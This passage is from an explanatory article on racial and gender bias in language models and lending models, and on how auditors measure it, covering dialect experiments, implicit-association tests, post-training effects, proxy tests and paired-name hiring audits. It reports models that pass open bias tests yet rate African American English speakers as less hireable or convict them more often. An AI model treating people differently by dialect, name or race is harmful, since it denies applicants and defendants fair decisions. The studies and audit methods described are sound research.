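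Hofmann and colleagues tested twelve language models, all versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most strongly with African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". These three words were also among the five that American survey participants chose most often for African Americans in 1933 and 1951. The models' answers were much more favourable when prompts asked openly about African Americans. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant", when asked openly, and only negative ones in response to the dialect.

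When the researchers then asked the models for decisions, the models associated speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants guilty of first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time with African American English and 22.8% with standard English.

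These figures show the direction of the effect better than its size in practice, because no court would try someone based on a tweet. Hofmann and colleagues concluded that a general bias against nonstandard writing could not account for the results, after testing the models with Appalachian English and with texts containing errors. The more features of African American English a text contained, the stronger the stereotypes became.

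These experiments did not vary race itself, so a lawyer would have to argue that dialect is a proxy for race. It is an imperfect proxy, since many Black Americans don't write in the dialect.

### Dialect tests on newer models

In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) ran a similar experiment between January and March 2026 on 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. Törnberg wrote 15 short introductions and 20 messages in both dialects and asked the models yes-or-no questions about them.

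All 19 models called speakers of African American English hireable less often, by an average of 30.5 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant in 14 of them. Sixteen also rated the speakers as less intelligent. The largest gap, 77 points, was in whether a text sounded professional. That question is partly about style, so the gaps in intelligence and hireability are better evidence of prejudice against the speaker. Törnberg used few texts and constructed them by applying a list of dialect features, but the agreement between models from nine organisations suggests that the problem is not specific to one company's training. The newest models tested date from 2025, and developers have released others since.

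Language models can show more dialect bias when they compare texts side by side. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) reused the 2,019 pairs of tweets with Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, first alone and then next to its translation. The researchers measured effect size in a common way, dividing the average difference in ratings by the standard deviation of the differences. Most effects were small to moderate when the models saw one tweet at a time. DeepSeek-V3's effects were about 52% larger on average when it saw the tweets side by side. A model that ranks applicants against each other may therefore discriminate more than a test on single applications would suggest.

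Kondapally and colleagues also found that stating the dialect often increased the bias in side-by-side comparisons, and they present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues. But Hofmann and colleagues asked openly about African Americans, while Kondapally and colleagues labelled a tweet with the name of its dialect and avoided mentioning any racial group. A model could respond favourably to the name of a group and still rate its dialect poorly.

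### Associations in models that pass open tests

Models also respond differently to direct and indirect questions when the questions use names and group labels. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) begins with tests that GPT-4 passes. For example, when a question about two people gave too little information to answer, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time.

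They then adapted the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people pair words with social groups. Models don't have comparable reaction times, so the researchers listed words and had the model write one of two group labels next to each. For a list of school subjects and the labels "girl" and "boy", the score is

(share of the girl's subjects that are humanities) + (share of the boy's subjects that are sciences) − 1

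A completely stereotypical answer scores 1, a balanced one scores 0 and one that completely reverses the stereotype scores −1. In one answer, GPT-4 gave each label seven subjects, five of which fitted the stereotype, so the score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another, it wrote "white" next to all eight pleasant words and "black" next to all eight unpleasant ones, so the score was 1.

The researchers tested 21 stereotypes on eight models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and Opus, Alpaca 7B, and three sizes of Llama 2. They found bias on average for 19 of the 21. Larger models tended to show more bias.

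In a second test, Bai and colleagues had the model write short profiles of a married couple, Ben and Julia, and decide which of them should lead a workshop on management and which should lead one on weddings. GPT-4 tended to give Ben the management workshop. With profiles of a Black and a White job candidate, it tended to recommend the Black candidate for a secretarial job and the White candidate for an executive job. GPT-4 gave less biased answers when asked about one person at a time. For example, it answered yes 91% of the time when asked about female students studying science.

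To see whether associations predict choices, the researchers gave GPT-4 both tasks in the same prompt. For each extra point of association bias, the odds of a discriminatory choice were about 2.7 times higher. This does not prove that the association caused the choice, because GPT-4 wrote its word pairs first and may partly have been staying consistent with them.

Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, adapted both tests to medicine and ran them on ten models in mid-2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All ten had stereotyped associations, most strongly for race. Stronger associations again predicted stereotyped decisions.

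Some newer models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test for fifteen stereotypes, with and without reasoning:

| Models | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1, o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
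| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The OpenAI row compares two different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole drop. The Claude row is stronger evidence because it compares a single model with reasoning off and on. Jia and colleagues found no significant benefit from reasoning in DeepSeek's models, which fits the uneven results in the table. A company therefore can't assume that a reasoning model is free of these associations.

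### What post-training changes

After a language model has learned from raw text, developers often collect people's judgments of its answers. They train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. People mark down openly racist answers, so these become rarer. An unfair rating of a single résumé is much harder to spot, because it may look reasonable on its own.

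Hofmann and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the difference between open and covert prejudice. Developers filter out openly racist text and collect feedback that discourages racist answers, but common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. On a favourability scale from −2 to 2, the adjectives that GPT-3 openly gave for African Americans averaged 0.22, and those from GPT-3.5, which was trained with human feedback, averaged 1.05. The average for adjectives the models associated with African American English stayed near −1.

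Feedback during post-training can also add to a model's prejudice. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, cite research showing that reward models often give lower scores to text in African American English. Training on those scores would push a model away from the dialect.

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) made a more controlled comparison, testing Llama 3 70B before and after post-training, so that both versions had learned from the same raw text. Post-training reduced how often the model agreed with a stereotype about Black people on open questions, from 49.6% to 8.1%. But on word association, where 50% would be unbiased, the stereotyped share rose from 64.1% to 91.4%.

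The researchers suspected that the post-trained model was interpreting "black" and "white" as colours. When they replaced these words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the stereotyped share fell to 38.5%, below the unbiased level. In the smaller Llama 3 8B, they found that the post-trained version's internal activity on ambiguous prompts represented the two words more as colours than as races. Replacing that activity with activity recorded from the phrase "Race: black and white" reduced the stereotyped share from 97.3% to 71.2%.

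The researchers changed one thing inside the model and its answers changed, which is good evidence that failing to represent race contributes to this model's bias. It also makes some of the most striking results for "black" and "white" harder to interpret, because if GPT-4 also treated the words as colours, its perfect score may partly reflect the use of darkness as a metaphor for evil. This problem does not affect the results for names or dialect.

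### Correcting too far

The 38.5% for names suggests that post-training can push a model past equal treatment. In Törnberg's experiments, all 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with White names, by 3 percentage points on average, but the same models rated speakers of African American English as 30 points less hireable. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected for names, which auditors can easily test, but have largely missed dialect.

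Feedback could push a model past equal treatment because it usually consists of judgments on individual answers, none of which shows when treatment has become equal. If people object when a model rejects a Black applicant but not when it rejects an equally qualified White one, training will keep moving the model towards favouring Black applicants after the gap has closed. This is only a possible mechanism. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, also suggest that post-training is why newer models no longer favour White names, but they did not test this.

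### How the wording of a job advert changes the result

The direction of the bias can also depend on the rest of the prompt. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested six small models that anyone can download, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma. They wrote twenty pairs of adverts, each pair for the same job title. One advert in each pair used inclusive language, such as "equal employment opportunity", and the other stressed cultural fit, with phrases like "polished professional style". Each model acted as a recruitment agent and rated from 1 to 10 how strongly it would recommend the job to a candidate. The prompt gave the candidate's race and no other background.

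| Candidate | Inclusive advert | Cultural-fit advert | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |
| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 |

With inclusive wording, the other groups scored 1.10 to 1.29 points higher than White candidates. Cultural-fit wording lowered everyone's scores, but White candidates' scores least. On average, it nearly closed the gap for Black candidates and narrowed it for the others. The gap reversed most clearly in Mistral, which scored non-White candidates 1.27 points below White ones when the advert stressed cultural fit.

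In a related experiment, the models answered as job seekers and rated their interest. When the prompt gave no race, switching to the cultural-fit advert lowered interest by 0.73 points. The drop was almost the same, 0.68, for a White job seeker, but 1.60 for a Black one. Since nothing else in the prompt changed, the race label caused the extra drop.

The models also responded to gendered wording. Women averaged 6.72 for adverts with words such as "competitive" and 7.53 for those with words such as "collaborative". Men's scores changed much less, from 6.85 to 7.11, so women were slightly behind men for the first kind of advert and ahead for the second. Most of the difference between women's two averages remained when the researchers hid the job titles and showed only the descriptions.

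These scores probably overstate the effect in real recruitment, where a model would also be given the candidate's experience. The task also allows a more innocent explanation, because an agent that recommends jobs to candidates might steer a Black candidate away from a firm that sounds unwelcoming. That would still treat the candidate differently because of race. An employer that tests a model with only one advert could miss a bias that appears with another.

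### How much researchers have traced to the training text

Minimizing the loss function makes a model learn patterns in its training text, and studies of word use show that the text contains stereotypes. However, none of these experiments traced a biased answer to particular passages. Hofmann and colleagues point to parodies of African American English on the web as one likely source, but they infer this from other research on how models absorb prejudice. Bai and colleagues describe their explanations as hypotheses, one of which is that human feedback makes a model's comparisons between people more biased because the feedback often consists of comparisons between answers.

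A model might also handle African American English badly because it has seen so little of it. Haq and Saldías cite a study which found that the dialect makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, partly because automatic filters for quality and toxicity remove it. Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models process the dialect better but show more covert prejudice, which suggests that unfamiliarity isn't the whole explanation. The filters could still matter if the text they let through gives a distorted picture of the people who speak the dialect.

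Some biases may not come from the training text. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, argue that models can form new ones while making decisions. For example, if the first person a hiring system chose from some group did badly, the system might avoid that group afterwards and never collect the evidence that would correct its bias.

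Researchers could test the training text directly by training two copies of a model, one without the suspected passages, and comparing their decisions. This would be expensive for a large model, and outsiders often can't see a commercial model's training data. The lack of such evidence also weakens the argument in British and EU law that a model can inherit the reasons of past decision-makers. A model trained on web pages has no identifiable group of past decision-makers, so a claimant would have to rely mainly on what the model does when the name, label or dialect changes.

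## Testing a model that works from recorded features

An auditor can test a model that works from recorded features in four steps:

1. List every input, where it came from and when the lender recorded it.
2. If the protected attribute is an input, change it alone and measure how the output changes.
3. If it is not an input, measure how well the inputs predict it.
4. Measure how far the output depends on whatever predicts it.

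Proxies are worth measuring even when race is an input, because a model can use both race and postcode.

Many lenders already do part of the first step by keeping "green and yellow and red lists for variables", according to research that Sharma cites. But an input can itself be the output of another model. Chien and colleagues describe a lawsuit by Massachusetts renters against the tenant-screening company SafeRent, partly over its use of credit scores, which tend to be lower for Black and Hispanic applicants. SafeRent settled in 2024 for $2.28 million. An auditor who tests only the screening model misses any discrimination that went into the credit score.

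### Changing the protected attribute alone

For a single applicant, the change in output is the controlled direct effect:

CDE(*z*′, *z* | *x*) = *f*(*x*, *z*′) − *f*(*x*, *z*)

Here *f* is the model, *x* the applicant's other features, *z* the applicant's recorded race and *z*′ the race the auditor enters instead. In the loan example, the model trained with race reproduces the clerks' rule, so changing a White applicant's recorded race to non-White raises the rate by two points, whatever the applicant's salary or postcode.

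In other models the effect varies from person to person. Suppose a lender charges non-White applicants two extra points, but only in poor postcodes. The controlled direct effect is then two points in poor postcodes and zero in wealthy ones. Grabowicz and colleagues summarise such a model by its marginal direct effect, which averages over all applicants:

MDE(*z*′, *z*) = E[CDE(*z*′, *z* | *X*)]

Half the applicants live in poor postcodes, so the marginal direct effect is one point. An older measure, the natural direct effect, can average over the features of one group only. It would be 1.8 points if the auditor used non-White applicants' postcodes and 0.2 if the auditor used White applicants' postcodes. Grabowicz and colleagues prefer the marginal version because the natural direct effect depends on an arbitrary choice of group.

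An average effect can hide discrimination. If the lender added a point for non-White applicants in poor postcodes and took one off in wealthy ones, the marginal direct effect could be zero. An auditor should also look at the individual effects, and count how many decisions they change once the lender applies its threshold.

SHAP values, short for Shapley additive explanations, divide one applicant's output among the features that produced it. If we treat all the features other than race as a single block, the value for race is

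SHAP(*z*) = ½ E[*f*(*x*, *z*) − *f*(*x*, *Z*′) + *f*(*X*′, *z*) − *f*(*X*′, *Z*′)]

where *X*′ and *Z*′ belong to an applicant drawn at random. It measures how far the output moves when the model gets this applicant's race instead of a random person's. Half the weight goes to the case where the model has this applicant's other features, and half to the case where it has the random person's. With more features, the calculation averages over every subset of them.

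In the loan example, race has a SHAP value of −1 for White applicants and +1 for non-White applicants, which again gives a difference of two points. But these values depend on the racial mix of applicants. If 90% were White, the values would be −0.2 and +1.8. Their average absolute value, the usual summary, would fall from 1 to 0.36, although the lender would still charge non-White applicants two points more. The marginal direct effect would stay at two, so it is the safer measure when a minority is small.

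Both averages also rely on combinations of features that hardly exist. In the census data that Weerts and colleagues used, almost nobody listed as "husband" is a woman. If an auditor changes only a husband's recorded sex, the model has almost no data on women listed as husbands, so its prediction may be a poor guide to how it treats actual women.

### Group gaps and zero effects

In the loan example, the group-blind model charges *β*₀ − *x*₁ − 0.8*x*₂, where *x*₂ stands for postcode. Race is not an input, so there is no race entry to change and all three measures are zero. Non-White applicants still pay 1.28 points more on average.

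It is tempting to treat that gap as proof. But a fair rule that charges only by salary would produce the same gap if the average salaries of the two groups differed by 1.28 units:

| Rule | Effect of changing race | Effect of changing postcode | Average racial gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *β*₀ − *x*₁ − *z* (trained with race) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| *β*₀ − *x*₁ − 0.8*x*₂ (trained without race) | 0 | 1.6 | 1.28 |
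| *β*₀ − *x*₁, equal average salaries | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *β*₀ − *x*₁, unequal average salaries | 0 | 0 | 1.28 |

*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) discusses causal tests using the real case of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of men and 35% of women. The gap arose because more women applied to departments with few places, and it vanished within departments. Equal averages don't prove that a rule ignores race, either. If non-White applicants' salaries were two units higher on average, the rule that uses race would charge both groups the same average rate.

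Showing that ordinary features explain every decision also doesn't settle whether a model discriminates. Chien and colleagues recount how New York's financial regulator investigated complaints that the Apple Card discriminated against women. The bank could identify the factors behind each decision, such as credit score, debts and missed payments, and in 2021 the regulator reported no evidence of unlawful discrimination. Its investigators had also run a regression analysis. The bank's explanations weren't enough, because salary and postcode fully explain the group-blind model's rates too.

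### Measuring how well the inputs predict the attribute

An auditor can measure how strong the proxies are by training a second model to predict race from the lender's inputs. A common score is the AUC, the chance that the second model ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the loan example, postcode alone gives an AUC of 0.9.

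Weerts and colleagues recommend predicting the protected attribute with the same type of model as the lender's, because a simple correlation could miss a combination of features that the lender's model can find. The AUC of this prediction also helps to predict how much biased labels will damage fairness. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* repeatedly removed the feature most correlated with the protected attribute and retrained the classifier, until it predicted the attribute no better than chance. As the AUC fell, so did that damage.

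A single score can miss the few values of a feature that reveal whether an applicant belongs to the protected group. To catch them, Sharma's test divides the feature into bands, computes the protected group's share of each band, and takes the highest share. The bands can't be too narrow, because a band with one applicant can have a share of 100% by chance.

The auditor also needs a threshold. If it is a fixed share, such as 95% of the people with a value belonging to the group, it is much harder to reach for a small group. For a group that is 3% of the population, the value would have to be about 614 times as common among members as among other people. Small groups would get almost no protection, so Sharma fixes this ratio instead and lets the share vary. In the loan example, poor postcodes have a ratio of 9.

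Sharma leaves the acceptable ratio to the lender and suggests basing it on features that lenders already accept, such as credit scores. This makes reviews consistent, but if an accepted feature is a strong proxy, the standard for other features will be lenient.

### Measuring how far the model relies on them

A model may ignore a strong proxy, so the auditor tests whether the model uses it by changing the proxy and holding the other inputs fixed. Changing a wealthy postcode to a poor one raises the group-blind model's rate by 1.6 points. Since 90% of non-White applicants and 10% of White applicants live in poor postcodes, postcode accounts for (0.9 − 0.1) × 1.6 = 1.28 points, which is the entire gap between the two groups.

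This still does not show why postcode has that weight. If floods made homes in poor postcodes riskier, postcode might deserve some weight even with fair labels. An auditor who has the training data can fit two regressions to the labels, one without race and one with it. On the clerks' rates, the weight on postcode is −0.8 without race and zero with it, so all of it came from race. If fair clerks had charged *β*₀ − *x*₁ − 0.5*x*₂ because of flood risk, the weight would be −0.5 both times. The comparison cannot distinguish biased clerks from a missing feature, such as savings, that differs by race, because adding race shrinks the weight on postcode in both cases.

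The auditor needs to use the labels rather than the group-blind model's own rates. Salary and postcode already determine those rates exactly, so the weight on postcode would be −0.8 in both regressions, and the model would pass even though its whole weight on postcode came from race.

Colorado's insurance regulator proposed a similar pair of regressions for life insurers in a 2023 draft. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) tried the method on car insurance quotes from 34 Illinois companies. The quotes were all for the same imaginary 30-year-old teacher, in different zip codes. They averaged 35% higher in zip codes where most residents were not White ($482, compared with $356 elsewhere), while the state's measure of risk was only 12% higher there.

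They then checked whether the weight on that risk measure changed when they added the racial make-up of the zip code. It changed by more than 10% for 16 insurers, and by 22% for one. None of the 34 changes was statistically significant by the standard formula. Huang and Hooker argue that this formula is wrong here because it assumes the two regressions are independent, although both use the same quotes. Their corrected formula gives a margin of error about one-twelfth as large, and all 34 changes are then significant.

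These results justify investigating the insurers, but they don't prove that any of them treats drivers differently by race. The regressions included only two legitimate factors, while real pricing formulas use many more, and the racial data describe neighbourhoods rather than individual drivers. Huang and Hooker connect the test to disparate impact and use the data as an illustration.

### Features that the decision itself affected

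An auditor who can't run the model may try to estimate the effect of race from past decisions by comparing people with the same recorded features. This goes wrong if the decision affected one of those features.

Suppose fair clerks charge half of each racial group 6% and the other half 8%. Borrowers miss more payments when their rate is higher. Non-White borrowers also miss more at any given rate, because they have less savings.

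| Borrowers | Number who miss a payment, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| White, 6% rate | 10 |
| White, 8% rate | 30 |
| Non-White, 6% rate | 30 |
| Non-White, 8% rate | 50 |

Among borrowers who missed a payment, the average rate is 7.5% for White borrowers and 7.25% for non-White borrowers. The auditor would conclude that the clerks overcharged White borrowers by a quarter of a point, even though the clerks ignored race. This happens because White borrowers seldom miss a payment when their rate is low, so a missed payment is a stronger sign of a high rate for them. This error, called collider bias, can also hide a real surcharge on non-White borrowers.

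Grabowicz and colleagues warn that training can build the same error into a model. If a developer used these rows to predict rates from race and payment record, the model would learn to charge White borrowers more. Changing the race entry would then change the model's rate, even though race had no effect on the clerks. The list of inputs should therefore include dates, so that the auditor can leave out anything recorded after the decision.

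### Whether anyone can change race and nothing else

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, objects to the idea of changing race while holding everything else fixed. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy puts on white makeup to see how New Yorkers treat a white man. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that researchers can work around the practical problem that nobody can change a person's race, but rejects the theory of race behind the test.

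Most scholars say that race is socially constructed, meaning that practices such as slavery, segregated housing and immigration law made the categories what they are. If so, race is more than skin colour or a box on a form. Living in a certain neighbourhood may be part of what it means to be Black in a segregated city, rather than a separate fact that an auditor can hold constant.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same argument about sex in Berkeley admissions. To calculate the controlled direct effect, a researcher imagines that everyone applies to the mathematics department, then compares applications marked "male" with applications marked "female". This assumes modularity, meaning that the researcher can change the link between sex and choice of department without changing the link between sex and admission. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many supposed effects of sex help give sex its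 social meaning, so a researcher cannot isolate sex from them.

One reply is that the test concerns the model's inputs. Grabowicz and colleagues point out that the inputs cause a model's predictions even if the model is wrong about causes in the world. An auditor can change the race recorded in a table without settling what race is, and if the rate changes, the model uses that entry.

This reply justifies the calculation, but it limits the result to the column labelled "race". An effect of two points shows that the model uses that column, while zero shows only that the model does not use it, so the auditor still has to decide whether another column amounts to race.

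In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) offer a way to make that decision explicit. They compare race to a colour such as red, which is always some particular shade. Changing an object from red to blue also changes its shade, but we can still say that a bird pecked at the object because it was red. Likewise, changing someone's race means changing some of the lower-level features that constitute it, and the researcher has to state which ones. In the group-blind model, changing race changes the rate by 1.6 points if postcode is one of those features and has no effect if it isn't. Mossé and colleagues accept that choosing the features takes a moral judgement, which researchers can express in the framework but can't derive from it.

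The objection therefore weakens a finding of no effect more than a finding of an effect. A lender that relies on a zero effect has assumed that everything else in its table is separate from race, whereas a lender whose rates change with the race entry gains little from arguing about what race is. Courts have not adopted the objection, and Weerts and colleagues note that courts still routinely compare a claimant with a hypothetical person who differs only in the protected attribute.

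### What the auditor needs

If race is an input, an auditor can measure its direct effect without knowing anyone's true race, by trying each value in turn. But measuring a gap between racial groups, or whether another feature acts as a proxy for race, requires data on applicants' race. Chien and colleagues report that when Allstate settled a case over racially discriminatory premiums, it could not notify the affected customers because it had no record of their race.

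Estimating race from surnames and addresses can mislead. Suppose an auditor of the loan models assumes that everyone in a poor postcode is non-White and everyone else is White. Under both the model trained with race and the one trained without it, the average rate is 7.8% in poor postcodes and 6.2% elsewhere. The auditor would report a gap of 1.6 points for each, which is too low for one model and too high for the other. Estimating race as a probability can also make proxies look weaker than they are, so Sharma suggests lowering the threshold.

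An auditor needs only to submit inputs and read outputs to measure direct effects. Comparing regressions on the labels also requires the training data. An auditor with no access to the model has only past decisions, which can show a gap that the recorded features don't explain, but not whether race or a missing feature caused it. Records of those decisions may also be hard to get. Chien and colleagues found that companies under investigation often hand over incomplete or inconsistent information. Mortgages are an exception, because federal law requires lenders to report data on them.

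An auditor who can repeat the training can also check whether an effect is stable. Panero and colleagues retrain on many random resamples of the data to get a range for the weight on each protected attribute. They suggest that a model is fair, in a statistical sense, if all these ranges include zero. Huang and Hooker reject this kind of inference because a small sample produces ranges so wide that almost any model would pass. Under their rule, a model passes if the whole range for the gap lies within a tolerance set in advance, and fails if the whole range lies outside it. Otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information".

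How many applicants an auditor needs to test depends on the claim. If the model always returns the same rate for the same inputs, one applicant whose rate changes when only the race entry is changed proves a direct effect. Showing that there is no effect takes a larger sample. If the rate changes for none of 300 randomly chosen applicants, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would change for fewer than 1% of all applicants.

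For a gap between groups, Huang and Hooker estimate the required number of applications from a pilot study:

*n* ≥ *n*₀*σ*²(1.64 + 0.84)² / (Δ − *d*)²

Here *n*₀ is the size of the pilot, *σ* its standard error, Δ the gap the auditor expects and *d* the tolerance. The two numbers in the middle limit the risk of passing an unfair model to 5% and give a fair one an 80% chance of passing. Suppose a pilot of 200 applications has a standard error of 0.3 points, the tolerance is 0.25 points and the auditor expects a gap of 0.1 points. The full audit then needs about 4,900 applications. With only 500, even a perfectly fair model could not pass, because the range would extend about 0.31 points on either side of the estimate, which is more than the tolerance.

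## Testing a language model with paired applications

A language model that reads résumés has no race column to edit, so an auditor has to change the text. In a paired audit, the auditor submits two applications that are identical except for a cue to a protected attribute, such as the applicant's name, and compares the decisions. Social scientists developed this kind of test to study human employers, whose reasoning they couldn't inspect either.

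### Testing employers with invented applicants

Researchers have tested employers for racial or ethnic discrimination by sending pairs of actors to interview for the same job. They matched a Black or Hispanic actor with a White one of similar height, age and dress, trained them to interview in the same style, and recorded who got the job. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) discusses two weaknesses of this method. No two people match on everything an employer might notice, and the actors knew the purpose of the study, which could have changed how they behaved.

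Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job adverts in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés, usually two stronger and two weaker ones per advert. In each pair, one résumé chosen at random got a Black-sounding name such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones, and the other got a White-sounding name such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker. Applicants with White names needed to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and applicants with Black names about 15. A White name raised callbacks as much as eight extra years of experience did. The gap was wider among the stronger résumés, so an audit that uses only one level of quality can misjudge the gap.

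They took the names from Massachusetts birth records, choosing those far more common in one racial group than in the other. For each name, they asked 30 people in Chicago which race it suggested, and they dropped names that didn't suggest the expected one. Maurice and Jerome failed this check, although both were distinctively Black names in the birth records.

*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) repeated the experiment with more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. Distinctively Black names reduced the chance of contact from an employer by an average of 2.1 percentage points, but the gap differed greatly between companies. There was no significant average gap between men and women, because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. An average over many language models can hide discrimination in the same way.

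Bertrand and Mullainathan had to send each employer different résumés, because an employer would notice duplicates. A language model that receives each application in a separate request has no record of the earlier one, so an auditor can submit the same résumé under both names. The two applications in each pair then differ only in the name.

### How to run a paired audit

An employer or outside auditor can proceed as follows:

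1. **Choose real tasks.** Use adverts and applications like those the system will handle, with the prompt the employer will use.
2. **Fix the content.** Keep the qualifications and everything else about the applicant the same, word for word.
3. **Vary the cue.** Use several names for each group. Pronouns, a stated race or a dialect can also serve as cues, but the results may differ between them.
4. **Choose the form of the answer.** A rating can reveal small differences, and a yes-or-no decision shows whether they change an outcome. A ranking makes applicants compete, so the auditor has to rotate their order.
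5. **Repeat some requests unchanged.** This shows how often the model changes its answer for no reason.
6. **Compare the answers within each pair.** For yes-or-no decisions, only the pairs that split, with a yes for one name and a no for the other, show a difference.

Gao and colleagues used this design to test hiring decisions by 14 models. They took 6,006 real adverts for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of applicants for each, which made 24,024 pairs. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a name typical of White Americans and the other a name typical of Black Americans. They told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether it would offer the applicant a phone interview. They set the temperature to zero so the model would give its most likely answer.

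### McNemar's test

GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in 22,628 of the 24,024 pairs. In 953 pairs it accepted only the applicant with the White-coded name, and in 443 only the one with the Black-coded name. The gap in acceptance rates is therefore

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

To check whether chance could explain this, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test. If the racial cue had no systematic effect, each split pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

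*χ*² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

where *b* and *c* are the numbers of split pairs in each direction. Subtracting 1 corrects slightly for the fact that counts are whole numbers. Here the statistic is 509² / 1,396, or about 186. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time. Put another way, 1,396 coin tosses should give about 698 heads, with a standard deviation of about 19, and 953 is more than 13 standard deviations too many.

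Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. GPT-4o-mini accepted 48% of applicants, and 381 of its split pairs favoured the White-coded name and 527 the Black-coded one. The gap in acceptance rates is only 0.61 points, but McNemar's statistic is about 23. An auditor who compared the two rates as if they came from unrelated applicants would have had a margin of error of about 0.9 points and missed the gap.

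McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, but the four pairs for each advert share an employer and a job. Gao and colleagues therefore also resampled whole adverts at random thousands of times, recalculating the gap each time. For GPT-3.5-turbo this gave a 95% range of 1.82 to 2.43 points, so the conclusion did not change.

The test detects only whether a model favors one group overall. GPT-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, accepted 13% of applicants. Its split pairs divided almost evenly, 1,382 to 1,421, so it passes. But it rejected the equally qualified Black-coded counterparts of more than 40% of the White-coded applicants it accepted. The model may have reacted to individual names, or its answers may vary even when the prompt is identical. Gao and colleagues don't report how often this happened, and Keita and colleagues note that a temperature of zero does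 not guarantee identical answers.

That difference matters to a rejected applicant, because the but-for test in *Bostock* concerns a single decision, not an average. If changing the name reliably changed the answer over repeated requests, the applicant would have evidence that the name caused the rejection. They would still need to show that the model was responding to the race or sex the name suggested.

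### Results for fourteen models

The table shows the results for all 14 models. Gaps are in percentage points. A positive race gap means the model favoured White-coded names, and a positive sex gap means it favoured men. A dagger marks a gap whose 95% range includes zero.

| Model | Only White-coded name accepted | Only Black-coded name accepted | Race gap | Sex gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
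| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | −0.14† | +0.11† |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16† | −0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 428 | 467 | −0.16† | −0.53 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35† | −5.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37 | −0.03† |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 786 | 881 | −0.40 | No result |
| GPT-4o-mini | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 404 | 571 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
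| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 543 | 792 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | −0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | −0.84 |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model from 2023 and the only one that clearly favoured White-coded names. Every later model either favoured Black-coded names or showed no clear gap. The comparison of men and women used 48,048 pairs for each of 13 models. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, while ten of the other twelve favoured women.

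Some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. With 14 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 50%. After a correction for this, which requires stronger evidence from each test, the race gaps for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast are no longer significant, and neither is the sex gap for Gemma 4 31B.

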